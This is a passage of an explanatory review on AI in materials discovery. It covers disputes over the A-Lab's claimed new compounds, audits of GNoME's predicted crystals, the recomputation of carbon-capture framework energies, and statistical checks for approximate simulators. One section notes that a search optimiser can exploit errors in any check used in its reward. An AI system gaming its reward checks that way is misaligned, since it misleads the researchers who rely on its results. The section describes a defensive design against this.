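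The A-Lab reported making a new, ordered compound. In this structure, ordering adds no peaks to the diffraction pattern and only slightly changes the heights of existing peaks. Leeman and colleagues fitted the A-Lab's pattern adequately with the known disordered compound and 2% nickel oxide by weight, so they see no reason to conclude that the A-Lab made a new compound. They add that very careful measurements of the peak heights might still reveal ordering, and that a different recipe might produce the ordered crystal.

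The A-Lab team and its critics could agree about what a powder contains but classify it differently. Under the team's rules, the disordered version of a target counts as a success, so the team could report a successful synthesis where its critics see a known compound.

### What the critics found

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised the first objections on social media soon after the article appeared. Palgrave then joined Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton to examine all 43 products, which included two that people had finished by hand. Leeman and colleagues sorted the problems in the 36 products they list as full successes into four kinds:

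| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit was too poor to support a conclusion | 18 |
| The fitted structure differed from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed the predicted ordering, and a disordered version was usually already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

Many products had more than one problem. The widely repeated finding that two thirds of the successes were probably known disordered compounds comes from the 24 in the third row. Yamazaki and colleagues' later search for disordered parents found a similar share, 21 of 35.

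Ba₂ZrSnO₆ had the first three problems. The A-Lab's fit left several clear peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues fit the data much better with four known phases, two of them unreacted starting materials. In their fit, the disordered version of the target made up only 21% of the sample, below the A-Lab's own threshold of 50%.

The Mg₃NiO₄ case is different because the recipe clearly worked in one sense. The product's repeating unit has the dimensions expected of a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide in the intended proportions. But the predicted ordering would produce a diffraction peak near 21°, which is missing, and the team had fitted the data with a disordered structure. Chemists had studied such mixtures for years. Five other products were very probably disordered lead-antimony oxides reported in the 1980s, which are related to the ancient pigment Naples yellow.

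Leeman and colleagues conclude that the A-Lab made no new materials. They accept that it made three compounds as predicted (CaFe₂P₂O₉, MnAgO₂ and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂), but other researchers had reported all three by the time the article came out. By this count the success rate is 3 out of 58, or 5%.

The critique is more convincing about what the A-Lab failed to prove than about what each crucible contained. Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the measurements from published plots, so their data were lower in quality than the originals, and they did not fully refit every product. For K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃, they fitted the pattern with a chromium-free phosphate and separate chromium oxide. If that fit is right, the target did not form, but titanium and chromium differ by only two electrons, so a chromium-containing phosphate would produce a very similar pattern. Measuring the elements in individual grains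 could help settle whether the target formed.

Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, told Chemistry World (2024) that the A-Lab's approach was "worthy of high-level publication". But she agreed that the software had mistaken substituted versions of the same compound for new ones, and said a knowledgeable person was still needed to interpret the data.

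### Why the totals differ

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 41 of 58 | Targets the A-Lab reported making in its 17-day run |
| 43 of 58 | The same 41, plus Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ and Mg₃NiO₄, which people made afterwards by heating the samples again |
| 36 full and 7 partial successes | Leeman and colleagues' division of the 43, where a partial success has less than 50% of the target |
| 35 of 36 | Full successes in which Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem |
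| 36 of 57 | Successes in the corrected article: the original 41, minus one withdrawn and four inconclusive |

The two groups of 36 differ because Leeman and colleagues' group includes the two compounds made by hand and leaves out the partial successes, while the corrected total covers only the automated run. Similarly, 35 is both the number of products that came from literature-based recipes and the number that Yamazaki and colleagues searched.

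The original article also gives three success rates: 71% for the automated run (41 of 58), 74% with the two extra compounds (43 of 58), and 78% after leaving out three targets whose computed energies looked wrong (43 of 55).

### The team's defence

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data. He accepted that a person could refine the patterns better but said the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". His reply and the later corrected article make a stronger case than the critics' 5% figure suggests.

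The A-Lab's recipe software had no published synthesis of its targets to copy, so it had to find its own recipe even for targets that chemists had already made. An earlier report helps the team in one respect, because it confirms that the compound can be made. The team acknowledges that the task was easier when the literature contained a recipe for a very similar compound, but human chemists also work by analogy.

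For their second argument, Szymanski and colleagues explain in the corrected article that databases of calculated crystals always list ordered structures, even for compounds that may be partly disordered in reality. On this view, a researcher who makes a disordered compound with the same composition and framework as a database entry has made the compound that the entry represents.

This is a reasonable standard for testing whether a laboratory can synthesize a compound, but it undermines the claim of novelty. If the disordered compound counts as the target, then any earlier report of it is also a report of the target. The team could count MgTi₂NiO₆ as new only if the ordering was real, and it had no evidence of ordering.

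The standard also weakens the experiment as a test of DFT. The energy that put MgTi₂NiO₆ on or near the hull was calculated for the ordered crystal. Making a disordered version in a hot furnace, where entropy favours mixing, doesn't show whether that energy was right. Leeman and colleagues add that disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties, so predictions for the ordered crystal may not apply to the product.

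### What the 2026 correction changed

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026), published in Nature on 19 January, withdrew the claim that the materials were new to science. The article's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials", and the abstract no longer calls the compounds novel. The team also withdrew one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, after finding that the training data had included it by mistake. That reduced the targets from 58 to 57 and the reported successes from 41 to 40.

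The correction says that the original novelty claims "were subject to misinterpretation" and meant only that the materials were new to the A-Lab's prediction platform. The original text is hard to read that way, because it said that, to the best of the team's knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports, and it described the literature checks behind that statement. The corrected introduction omits the statement.

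The team then reanalysed the diffraction patterns for the remaining 40 successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive, because X-ray diffraction alone could not separate the target from other known phases. Reviewers assessed this work after publication.

The team maintains that the A-Lab made the other 36, a success rate of 63%. They report that each of these patterns can be fitted well only if the target is included, though many of the samples contain prominent by-products. They count a disordered version as the target, so for products such as MgTi₂NiO₆ their claim is compatible with Leeman and colleagues' fits, which include the disordered version. This does not settle cases like K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃, where the critics' fit leaves out the target.

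The corrected article's supplementary information, also titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, shows that little of the novelty claim could have been right. It covers 42 compounds that the team does not list as failures, including the four inconclusive ones and the two made by hand. For 38 of them, it cites an earlier report of the same or a closely related material, often a disordered one. The exceptions are CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄. Leeman and colleagues had judged the original fits for the last three too poor to support any conclusion. They had also noted that the expected pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of a known compound without calcium. The team has since redone its fits, but these four would need especially strong evidence to count as discoveries.

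### How reliable the automated reading is

The reanalysis gives a rough measure of the software's accuracy. People agreed with the software in 36 of 40 cases (90%) and found the other four undecidable. This is encouraging if the question is only whether some version of the target was present. But the same team built the software and checked its results, and the 90% covers only samples the software had accepted, so it doesn't show how often the software missed a target. It also doesn't show whether the software got the ordering right, because ordered and disordered versions both counted as the target.

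The corrected article claims less for the software than the original did. It describes the automated analysis as generally reliable for identifying a sample's main phase, but says it may not identify mixtures conclusively. Mixtures are common in this kind of synthesis, and the A-Lab's short heating time probably left many reactions incomplete.

The team used reinforcement learning to train the program that carried out the Rietveld refinements, rewarding it for lowering R_wp and penalizing it for taking too many steps without improvement. It trained on only eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃. The team then tested the program on three mixtures of two known compounds and got reasonably accurate proportions. Neither the training nor the test required it to choose between an ordered and a disordered structure, or to notice that a phase was missing from the list it was given.

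R_wp is also an incomplete reward. Leeman and colleagues explain that slightly wrong peak shapes can raise R_wp as much as a peak missing from the model, even though the shapes may hardly matter and the missing peak may mean that the whole structure is wrong. Human experts therefore look at the plot as well as R_wp, but Microsoft's refinement of its tantalum-chromium oxide shows that people can publish physically impossible fits too.

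By June 2026, the A-Lab was relying on software even more. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the lab runs experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, and that an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round. The agent may well read diffraction patterns better than the 2023 software did, but at that speed people could not refine every pattern by hand, as the team eventually did for the 40 disputed ones.

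### How the prediction got into the measurement

The A-Lab's neural network learned to recognize phases from simulated patterns. For each target, the team trained it on known structures containing the target's elements, plus the computed structure of the target itself. PBE overestimates crystal volume by about 4% on average, which shifts the peaks, so the team first corrected the computed structure's dimensions. Without this correction, the software might have missed targets that were present. But training on the predicted structure also made it one of the phases the network could identify, and the refinement program then adjusted the chosen structures to improve their fit to the measured pattern.

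If the automated fit was poor and the team suspected disorder, they refitted the pattern with a disordered version of the target. The target counted as made if either version fitted. The experiment could therefore reject a target's composition or overall framework, but it could not count against the predicted ordering, even though the ordering was often all that distinguished the target from a known compound.

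For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the main difference between the ordered and disordered patterns is a peak at 9.3°, which the A-Lab's scans missed because they started at 10°.

Suppose a chemist initially thinks that an ordered and a disordered product are equally likely. If the ordered model would fit acceptably 95% of the time when the product is ordered and 90% of the time when it is disordered, an acceptable fit raises the probability of order only from 50% to 51%. If ordering would cause a clear extra peak, so that the ordered model would fit a disordered product only 5% of the time, the same result would raise the probability to 95%. The sample and the instrument could be equally good in both cases, but the measurement separates the prediction well from its closest alternative only in the second.

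Some of the A-Lab's experiments were strong checks on DFT. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead, which the software identified even though DFT places this well-known compound 120 meV per atom above the hull. The team concluded that DFT had probably underestimated the stability of LaMnO₃, and that with a more accurate energy for LaMnO₃, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would no longer be on the hull.

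Leeman and colleagues recommend testing every claimed new material against the known compounds that could have formed from the same ingredients, including disordered versions of the target. The new structure would have to fit the diffraction pattern better than these alternatives do. Under that rule, the published pattern for MgTi₂NiO₆ would not have proved the predicted ordering, and the sample would have needed a more sensitive measurement before anyone could call it a new material.

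## What expert audits of the published lists found

Nobody has made most of the crystals on GNoME's list, so auditors have to compare its entries with what chemists already know, whereas the A-Lab's critics could re-examine measurements of real powders. In the best-known audit, *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) showed convincingly that the list has several common faults, but they examined too few entries to estimate how many good predictions it contains.

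### What Cheetham and Seshadri examined

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri are experimental materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They started with GNoME Explorer, a section of the Materials Project's website that gave detailed structures for 2,047 of the crystals. They read the first 250 entries for signs that the crystals were not new. They then drew 10 entries at random from the full list of stable crystals, which had 384,870 entries at the time, and ran some counts on the whole list.

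They wanted proposals that were credible, novel and useful. In their terms, a proposal is credible if a laboratory could make the predicted compound, novel if it is more than a trivial extension of a known one, and useful if there is some evidence that it could do something. They reported "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three conditions. These are some of their examples:

| GNoME entry | Closest known compound | Difference |
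|---|---|---|
| TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄ | Ho₃Co | Three similar rare earths, each on its own sites |
| TbSmSeO₂ | La₂SeO₂ | Two similar rare earths, each on its own sites |
| Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁ | Zr₄Ir₂N | Hafnium, zirconium and niobium on separate sites |
| K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂ | K₃Nd(PO₄)₂ | Arsenic in place of phosphorus |
| Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈ | Ge₃.₉Nb₂₀.₄Rh₅.₉ | Different elements in the same structure |
| TbSmF₃₀ | None | Contains many separate fluorine molecules |

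Terbium, holmium and thulium are so alike that in TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄ they would almost certainly share sites. Writing Ln for any rare earth simplifies the formula to Ln₁₂Co₄, or Ln₃Co, which chemists have made with most of the rare earths. Unusual formulas also obscured some compounds' links to known ones. The database lists one compound as Ac(ErB₈)₃, which a chemist would write as AcEr₃(B₆)₄ and recognize as a member of a well-known family of borides.

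TbSmF₃₀ has a different problem. It contains far more fluorine than the two metals could bind. Cheetham and Seshadri suspect that such entries come from the difficulty of assigning an energy to a gas. One possible source of the error is the correction that databases apply to fluorides to offset PBE's error for fluorine gas. If a program also applies this correction to fluorine atoms still paired in molecules, the crystal will look more stable than it is.

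The 10 random entries gave similar results. Cheetham and Seshadri found a corresponding known structure in the ICSD for each, usually with higher symmetry than the GNoME version. Only Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈ had the same symmetry as its known relative. They called it impressive that the method could find new compositions of this kind.

The symmetry counts cover the whole list, so they have no sampling error. The four most common symmetry groups cover about 35% of the entries, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. Of the 24 most common groups in the ICSD, only one lacks a centre, and it accounts for 1% of structures. Cheetham and Seshadri attribute most of this difference to metals that DFT places on separate sites but that would mix in a real sample. Jakob and colleagues later estimated that 80 to 84% of the list would be disordered, which fits this explanation.

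They also counted 18,138 entries (4.7%) containing scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, actinium and protactinium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium.

### Which objections concern facts

GNoME's prediction that TbSmF₃₀ is stable is probably an error, though an experiment or a better calculation could settle the question. Robert Palgrave, one of the A-Lab's critics, made a similar objection to H₂O₁₁, another of GNoME's predictions, in 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*.

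The ordered rare-earth compounds are harder to classify. TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄ might have the lowest energy at absolute zero. The DFT result would then be right, but it would still be a poor prediction of what forms in a furnace.

K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂ is not necessarily an error. Swapping arsenic for phosphorus is an obvious idea, but the resulting compound could still be one that nobody has made. Cheetham and Seshadri describe new compositions in known structure types as an important goal of materials chemistry, so their objection depends on how they distinguish a new compound from a trivial extension.

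An actinium compound may be exactly as stable as DFT predicts. But listing such compounds contradicts Merchant and Cubuk's announcement that GNoME had "multiplied the number of technologically viable materials known to humanity", because a compound of an element that exists only in milligrams isn't technologically viable under any ordinary definition.

The dispute over the word "material" is different because no measurement could settle it. Merchant and colleagues used the word for any crystal that DFT predicts to be stable. Cheetham and Seshadri reserve it for compounds with a demonstrated function, and conclude that GNoME reported no new materials, only a list of proposed compounds. By their definition, the list would contain no materials even if a laboratory could make every entry.

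Merchant and colleagues highlighted 528 possible lithium-ion conductors for batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri's one testable criticism of usefulness was that the examples Merchant's team mentioned contain elements such as tellurium and iodine, which let lithium move easily but tend to break down at a battery's voltage.

### How the GNoME team replied

Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in the paper and had deliberately put different elements into known structures. The second point is a fair answer to the complaint about K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂, but it doesn't address the ordering of nearly identical metals.

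Merchant and colleagues also claimed 45,500 new prototypes, or basic arrangements of atoms, compared with 8,000 in the Materials Project. They said that simply replacing elements could not have produced the new ones. Cheetham and Seshadri expected few new structure types. Part of the disagreement may come from how atoms are ordered, since a program that gives three rare earths separate sites can classify the result as a new arrangement. Nobody has shown how many of the 45,500 arose this way.

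Merchant and colleagues had also rechecked some of the crystals with r2SCAN. Of the crystals they tested, 84% of those with two or three elements and 86.8% of those with four were still more stable than the competing phases. This is good evidence that most of the results do not depend on PBE. But the r2SCAN calculations used the same kind of ordered structures, so they could not detect disorder.

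In October 2025, a DeepMind spokesperson told Nature that other researchers had independently made more than 700 of the predicted compounds. These are the 736 ICSD matches described earlier, made by chemists who were not working from GNoME's list.

The spokesperson also said that GNoME structures had helped guide the synthesis of several previously unknown caesium compounds. This apparently refers to *Efficient Exploratory Synthesis of Quaternary Cesium Chlorides Guided by In Silico Predictions* (Miura, Aykol and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration that included DeepMind researchers. The team chose targets by predicted stability and available ingredients, then used X-rays to track what formed as they heated the mixtures. They made one new compound, Cs₂LiIrCl₆, and new structural forms of Cs₂LiCrCl₆ and Cs₂LiRuCl₆, and they also reported their failures. Because predictions guided these experiments,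 the results are better evidence of GNoME's usefulness than the 736 matches, but three successes in one chemical family are weak evidence about the rest of the list. The family also largely avoids the disorder problem, because lithium and iridium carry different charges and are much less likely to mix than two rare earths.

Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a lead author of the GNoME paper who has since left DeepMind to found the start-up Periodic Labs, accepted in the same Nature article that many of the ordered structures will probably turn out to be disordered. Cubuk said GNoME's main purpose is to point researchers towards compounds that deserve further work. This claim is much more modest and easier to defend than those in the announcement Cubuk co-wrote. The list's usefulness for that purpose depends on what share of its entries are worth pursuing.

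### What a small sample can show

Suppose an auditor draws n entries at random and none of them qualifies. If the true share of qualifying entries is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 250 random entries, the upper limit is 1.2%. Even this small share of 384,870 is about 4,600 crystals, which could be a very valuable collection.

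Cheetham and Seshadri's 250 entries do not support even this conclusion, because they were the first 250 on a page. The order may be related to quality, for instance if entries from the same batch of calculations appear together. All the good ones could then come after the first 250. GNoME Explorer was also a small selection from the full list, so even a random sample of it would only describe those 2,047 crystals. Cheetham and Seshadri called their reading selective and did not report a verdict on each entry, so zero out of 250 is not an actual count.

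Since all 10 of their random entries had a known structural relative, the share of the full list without one is probably below 26%. (For a sample this small, the exact formula gives a lower figure than 3/n.) But 26% of the list is about 100,000 crystals, so the list could still contain many new structures. If each of the 45,500 claimed prototypes belonged to just one crystal, those crystals would make up about 12% of the list, and a random sample of 10 would miss all of them 28% of the time.

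Nine of the same 10 entries had a different symmetry from their known relative, which suggests that the true share across the whole list is between about 55% and nearly 100%. A small sample can therefore show that a fault is common, but it can't rule out a few thousand excellent predictions.

A better audit would divide the list into groups and draw entries at random from each, which statisticians call stratified sampling. In this invented example, the auditors define a good entry in advance as one that is both credible and novel:

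| Group | Entries | Drawn at random | Good | Estimated good entries in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar metals on separate sites | 267,000 | 100 | 2 | 5,340 |
| Scarce radioactive elements | 18,000 | 0 | excluded by rule | 0 |
| All others | 100,000 | 150 | 30 | 20,000 |

The list would then contain about 25,000 good entries, with a 95% range of roughly 16,000 to 35,000. A simple random sample of 250 would give a slightly wider range. More importantly, the auditors would learn where the good entries are, so chemists could start with the group in which one entry in five is good.

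Much of the work in such an audit is finding the known crystal most similar to each one on the list. Widdowson and Kurlin (2025), in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance help navigate*, automate this step. Their program describes each atom by the distances to its 100 nearest neighbours, ignoring the elements, and finds the most similar known crystal within seconds. Tiny shifts in the atoms' positions can completely change a crystal's official symmetry, but they change these distances only slightly. Widdowson and Kurlin used the program to find near-duplicates of the A-Lab's 43 products. A match shows only that the arrangement of atoms is known, so a chemist still has to decide whether the elements make the crystal a new compound.

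### Frameworks for capturing carbon dioxide

In another audit, of metal-organic frameworks, the critics could repeat the calculations. These frameworks are porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms, and some might capture carbon dioxide directly from air. Air contains only about 420 parts per million of carbon dioxide, so a suitable framework must bind it strongly. It must also bind carbon dioxide in preference to water vapour.

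In *The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery* (2024), Sriram, Choi and colleagues at Meta, Georgia Tech and Oak Ridge National Laboratory used DFT to look for such frameworks. Most of the 8,412 frameworks in their dataset either came from a database of experimentally reported structures or were made by removing some of the organic links from those structures. They counted a framework as promising if binding carbon dioxide released more than 0.5 eV, and more energy than binding water did. Both conditions held for 135 of 5,079 intact frameworks and 107 of those with missing links.

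Berend Smit, a computational chemist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, told Nature that excitement about its AI tool had left the team "a little bit blinded to the reality". But the list of promising frameworks came directly from the DFT calculations, which the team also used to train its AI models.

#### The step that failed

The calculation subtracts one large energy from another:

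binding energy = energy of framework with molecule − energy of empty framework − energy of molecule

A negative result means that binding releases energy. The mistake was in the energy of the empty framework. Relaxation moves atoms only to a nearby energy minimum, so it can miss an arrangement with lower energy. Adding a molecule can push the framework into that arrangement, and the calculation then counts the energy released by the rearrangement as binding energy.

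Suppose an empty framework settles into an arrangement 0.3 eV above its lowest-energy one. Carbon dioxide then pushes it into the lowest-energy arrangement and binds with a true energy of 0.35 eV. The calculation includes the 0.3 eV difference and reports 0.65 eV, so the framework passes the test. If a researcher removes the carbon dioxide and relaxes the empty framework again, it stays in the lowest-energy arrangement, and the corrected binding energy of 0.35 eV fails the test.

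This is the same kind of mistake as leaving AB out of the convex hull. The individual energies may be accurate, but the comparison lacks a lower-energy alternative.

Jin, Garcia and Smit (2025), in *Correspondence on “The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery”*, repeated the calculations with this extra relaxation. They relaxed each empty framework from its original structure, from the structure left after removing carbon dioxide, and from the structure left after removing water, then used the lowest of the three energies. They used the same functional as the original team, and the two teams' energies agreed well for the same structures, so the functional is an unlikely cause of the discrepancy.

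Jin and colleagues found only one framework that met both conditions, and it was not on the original list. They also discarded about 40% of the structures in the underlying database because a checking program had flagged them as electrically charged. Automatic cleaning of the experimental data had sometimes removed charged molecules or left out hydrogen atoms. DFT can relax such a structure as if it were neutral, but the structure no longer represents the compound that chemists made.

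The reanalysis doesn't show that every original candidate fails. Jin and colleagues had limited computing power, so they left out frameworks with 500 or more atoms in the repeating unit and those with unpaired electrons. The original team had picked 10 frameworks for synthesis after checking them by hand against the experimental reports. Seven of these contain copper and one contains nickel, metals that often have unpaired electrons, so the reanalysis may have skipped several of the strongest candidates.

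#### The authors' response

The original team already knew about the problem. It had found lower-energy empty structures for 690 intact frameworks and 625 with missing links, and had warned that some database entries were unreliable. Three of its members, Brabson, Medford and Sholl, agreed in *Comparing classical and machine learning force fields for modeling deformation* (2025) that relaxing the empty framework again is necessary to avoid overestimating binding. They said the team had done this for only some materials because the dataset was so large.

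A new version of the dataset applies the step throughout. In *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks*, Sriram, Brabson and colleagues (2025) report that the corrections weakened the median binding energy by more than 0.1 eV and that the new values replace the old ones. They also fixed a separate numerical shortcut that had caused errors above 0.2 eV in about 7% of a test sample.

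Lowering the empty framework's energy does not automatically correct the comparison with water, because the same value enters both binding energies and cancels in their difference. In the invented example, suppose water truly binds with 0.40 eV, but the calculation with water leaves the framework in its worse arrangement. The correction reduces the calculated binding energy from 0.65 to 0.35 eV for carbon dioxide and from 0.40 to 0.10 eV for water. Carbon dioxide still appears to bind more strongly, although water actually does. To fix this, researchers would also have to relax the framework with water, starting from the better arrangement.

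The team did not accept the objection to charged structures. It kept the flagged frameworks, though users can choose a version without them. It argued that the reliability of such checks is unclear because every framework had been relaxed with DFT in a neutral cell. This does not answer Jin and colleagues' point that a neutral calculation can still describe a compound with missing atoms.

Both teams also relied on PBE. The original team acknowledged that PBE, without a Hubbard U, makes molecules bind too strongly to exposed metal atoms. Of its promising intact frameworks, 72% contain such atoms. Correcting the empty framework's energy does not fix this overbinding.

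Measurements can reveal errors that the two sets of calculations share. One of the 10 frameworks picked for synthesis, a cadmium compound with the database code QOVSOL, had a calculated binding energy of 0.93 eV for carbon dioxide. The original paper also lists a measured uptake of only 0.1 millimoles per gram at 150 millibars of carbon dioxide, about 350 times its pressure in outdoor air. Such a low uptake is hard to reconcile with strong binding, unless the gas could not reach most of the binding sites.

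## Designing checks around an approximate simulator

Auditors found the errors in GNoME's list and in the carbon dioxide frameworks only after publication. Research teams can run checks before they announce results, but each check catches only some kinds of error.

### Implausible scores and missing competitors

The check that takes the least effort is a limit on how good a score may be. It requires only a judgement about what is physically plausible, and it removes calculations that have gone badly wrong. In the earlier example with one failed calculation in a thousand, about 2% of the crystals scoring at least 100 meV per atom better than average had failed calculations. Rejecting everything that scored more than 200 meV better would cut that share to about 0.3%, but it would also reject one sound crystal in 700.

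Such a limit does not catch errors of ordinary size, and it can reject real discoveries. Prakash and colleagues penalize any crystal more than 100 meV per atom below the hull, a rule that would have penalized all six of the purest compounds that Gautier and colleagues made. The penalty makes sense inside a training loop, where nobody looks at individual crystals. At the end of a search, a person could inspect the outliers instead.

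To deal with missing competitors, a check can abstain when the hull is sparse, an approach Prakash and colleagues also used. The number of nearby phases is only a rough guide, since a hull with 20 phases can still lack the one that matters. Abstaining also means giving up on the least explored chemistry, where many undiscovered compounds may be.

Filling in the hull is more thorough, and *CrystalJev* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can change the number of candidates counted as stable. The team generated 8,000 new candidates by swapping ions in known crystals, ranked them with a learned potential and computed the energies of the top 100 with DFT. Against the Materials Project's hull, 98 of the 100 were stable, but with the same energies only 52 were stable after the team added phases from Alexandria, another large database of computed crystals.

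### What agreement between models can reveal

A team can also run several potentials or functionals on the same crystal and distrust the result if the predictions disagree. Extra potentials add little computing time, but extra functionals add much more.

Disagreement between models reveals only the errors they do not share. Suppose several potentials share an error from PBE with a standard deviation of 30 meV per atom, and each adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 meV per atom. The difference between two potentials then has a standard deviation of only 14 meV per atom, while the standard deviation of each potential's total error is 32 meV per atom. In a real case, 12 potentials failed in the same way on silver perchlorate. Comparing models also cannot reveal a missing phase or a disordered site if every model uses the same hull and the same ordered crystal.

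Some methods estimate uncertainty from a single potential by moving the atoms slightly and measuring how much the prediction changes. Basu and Chakraborty tried this on 200 materials and found that the estimate had almost no correlation (0.04) with the potential's failures. Their definition of failure is doubtful, as explained earlier, but the result is plausible because a potential that has learned something false about a whole chemical family can still make very consistent predictions about it.

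### A verifier that the search never uses

A search can learn to exploit any check that contributes to its reward, so it helps to keep a stronger check out of the reward. Prakash and colleagues did this with DFT, which they describe as "the one check no reward used". A reserved check reveals whether the search has exploited errors in the check used for the reward, but it misses errors that both share.

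The reserved verifier is no longer independent if designers keep revising the reward until the verifier's results look good. Suppose ten reward designs each produce crystals on which DFT agrees with the learned potential 80% of the time. If the team checks 22 crystals from each design, any one design has about a 15% chance of reaching 20 or more agreements, and the chance that at least one of the ten reaches 20 is about 81%. A team that reported only that design would overstate its reliability, even though DFT never entered the reward. The team can avoid this by saving some DFT calculations for one final check after all the design decisions.

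### Searching for the simulator's failures

Benchmarks test a potential on a fixed set of cases, so they can miss failures elsewhere. *MLIP Detective* (Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, Preferred Networks, September 2026) uses language-model agents to look for these failures.

The lead agent receives the potential, its benchmark results, several other potentials for comparison and a document listing eight physical constraints, such as the requirement that forces match the slope of the energy. The agent proposes a failure and must write down what it expects before seeing any evidence. Other agents then run simulations to test the idea. The lead agent can reject the idea or pass it to a human expert, but it cannot confirm a failure. The search uses no new DFT calculations, and the expert decides whether to run any.

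Okuno and colleagues treat the two kinds of evidence differently in their instructions. Breaking an exact physical constraint proves that a potential is wrong, while disagreement between potentials proves only that at least one of them is wrong, not which.

In one run, the agent noticed that the potential MACE-MPA-0 made large errors for oxygen on nickel and cobalt surfaces. It suspected the training data, which mixed plain PBE energies with energies that include a Hubbard U correction. The Materials Project applies this correction to certain transition metals only when oxygen or fluorine is present. The agent therefore predicted that the errors would also appear with six other metals and with fluorine, but not with sulfur.

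The agents tested 112 combinations of a metal surface and an attached atom or molecule. In 27 of the 40 combinations where the correction would apply, the potential gave the attached state a higher energy than the separated pieces. This happened in none of the other 72. Other researchers had recently reported the same fault, and Okuno and colleagues cannot rule out that the language model's training data included information about it.

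An earlier prototype revealed a failure that a benchmark had missed because it tested only the position where the molecule is bound to the surface. The MACE-MPA-0 potential predicts how strongly carbon monoxide binds to copper to within 0.04 eV of experiment. But as the molecule leaves the surface, the potential gives a barrier of 0.208 eV, compared with 0.022 eV from DFT.

These searches show that a failure exists but not how common it is. Okuno and colleagues report that the agents rarely look for kinds of failure that the human-written document doesn't suggest. The team has not yet compared the agents with random or expert-designed searches, and an expert has to spend time on every finding. Basu and Chakraborty's search cost only about $18, but its definition of failure would have penalized a perfect copy of DFT. Someone therefore needs to check what an automated search counts as a failure.

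### Sending doubtful cases to a better check

Active learning uses expensive calculations or experiments where they are most informative, usually on cases the model is unsure about. Kang and colleagues give a rule for when this is worthwhile. Suppose a success is worth 1, an attempt costs c, and a candidate has a probability p of success. The most that a further check can be worth is

the smaller of p × (1 − c) and (1 − p) × c

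Suppose a success is worth 1, an attempt costs 0.5 and a DFT calculation costs 0.05. A candidate with a 50% chance of success is worth computing, because a perfect answer would be worth 0.25. For a candidate with a 95% chance, a perfect answer would be worth only 0.025, so the team should attempt it directly. With these costs, DFT is worth running only for candidates whose probability of success is between 10% and 90%.

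Many pipelines instead start with the most promising candidates. Kang and colleagues compared this with starting with the candidates for which the decision whether to attempt them was closest. In both cases, they had enough computing time to relax a tenth of the candidates with a learned potential. Starting with the most promising candidates achieved at most 4% of the benefit of relaxing every candidate, because the team would have attempted those candidates anyway. Starting with the closest decisions achieved 76 to 78% on average.

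With this approach, candidates the model confidently misjudges never reach the better check. The candidates that do reach it are a biased sample, so estimating how many candidates are good requires a random sample. In simulated searches that recalibrated their predictions on the crystals they had selected, the predictions underestimated the number of stable crystals left in the pool by 76 to 80%.

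### Estimating how many accepted crystals are real

Prediction-powered inference combines many predictions with a small random sample of real tests. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the average prediction and subtract the average error found in the tests:

estimate = average prediction for untested crystals − average of (prediction − outcome) for tested crystals

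Suppose a search accepts 10,000 crystals, and a model predicts each one's probability of forming in the laboratory. A team tries to make 100 of them, chosen at random. The average prediction for these 100 is 0.72, but only 41 form, so the predictions were too high by 0.31 on average. The average prediction for the untested crystals is 0.70, so their estimated success rate is 0.70 − 0.31 = 0.39.

With n tested and N untested crystals, the 95% margin of error is

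1.96 × √[variance of (prediction − outcome) / n + variance of predictions / N]

If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.6 with the outcomes, the margin is 0.08. The 100 tests alone would give an estimate of 0.41 with a margin of 0.10, so using the predictions narrows the margin about as much as running 50 extra tests would.

Weak predictions can make the estimate worse. With a correlation of 0.1, the margin would be slightly larger than with the tests alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a tuned version that multiplies every prediction by a weight, λ. Setting λ to zero ignores the predictions. The estimate is right on average for any λ fixed in advance, even if the predictions are biased.

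Researchers usually choose λ from the same small sample, which adds error. For normally distributed data, *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the tuned method helps only if the correlation is at least 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.10 for 100 tests and 0.24 for 20. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that teams that treat predictions as measurements will plan too few tests.

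The method assumes that the tested and untested crystals come from the same population and that the model's training data excluded the tested outcomes. It also treats those outcomes as correct. If some of the 59 failures came from bad recipes, 0.39 is the success rate of this laboratory's recipes, and the share of crystals that can be made is higher.
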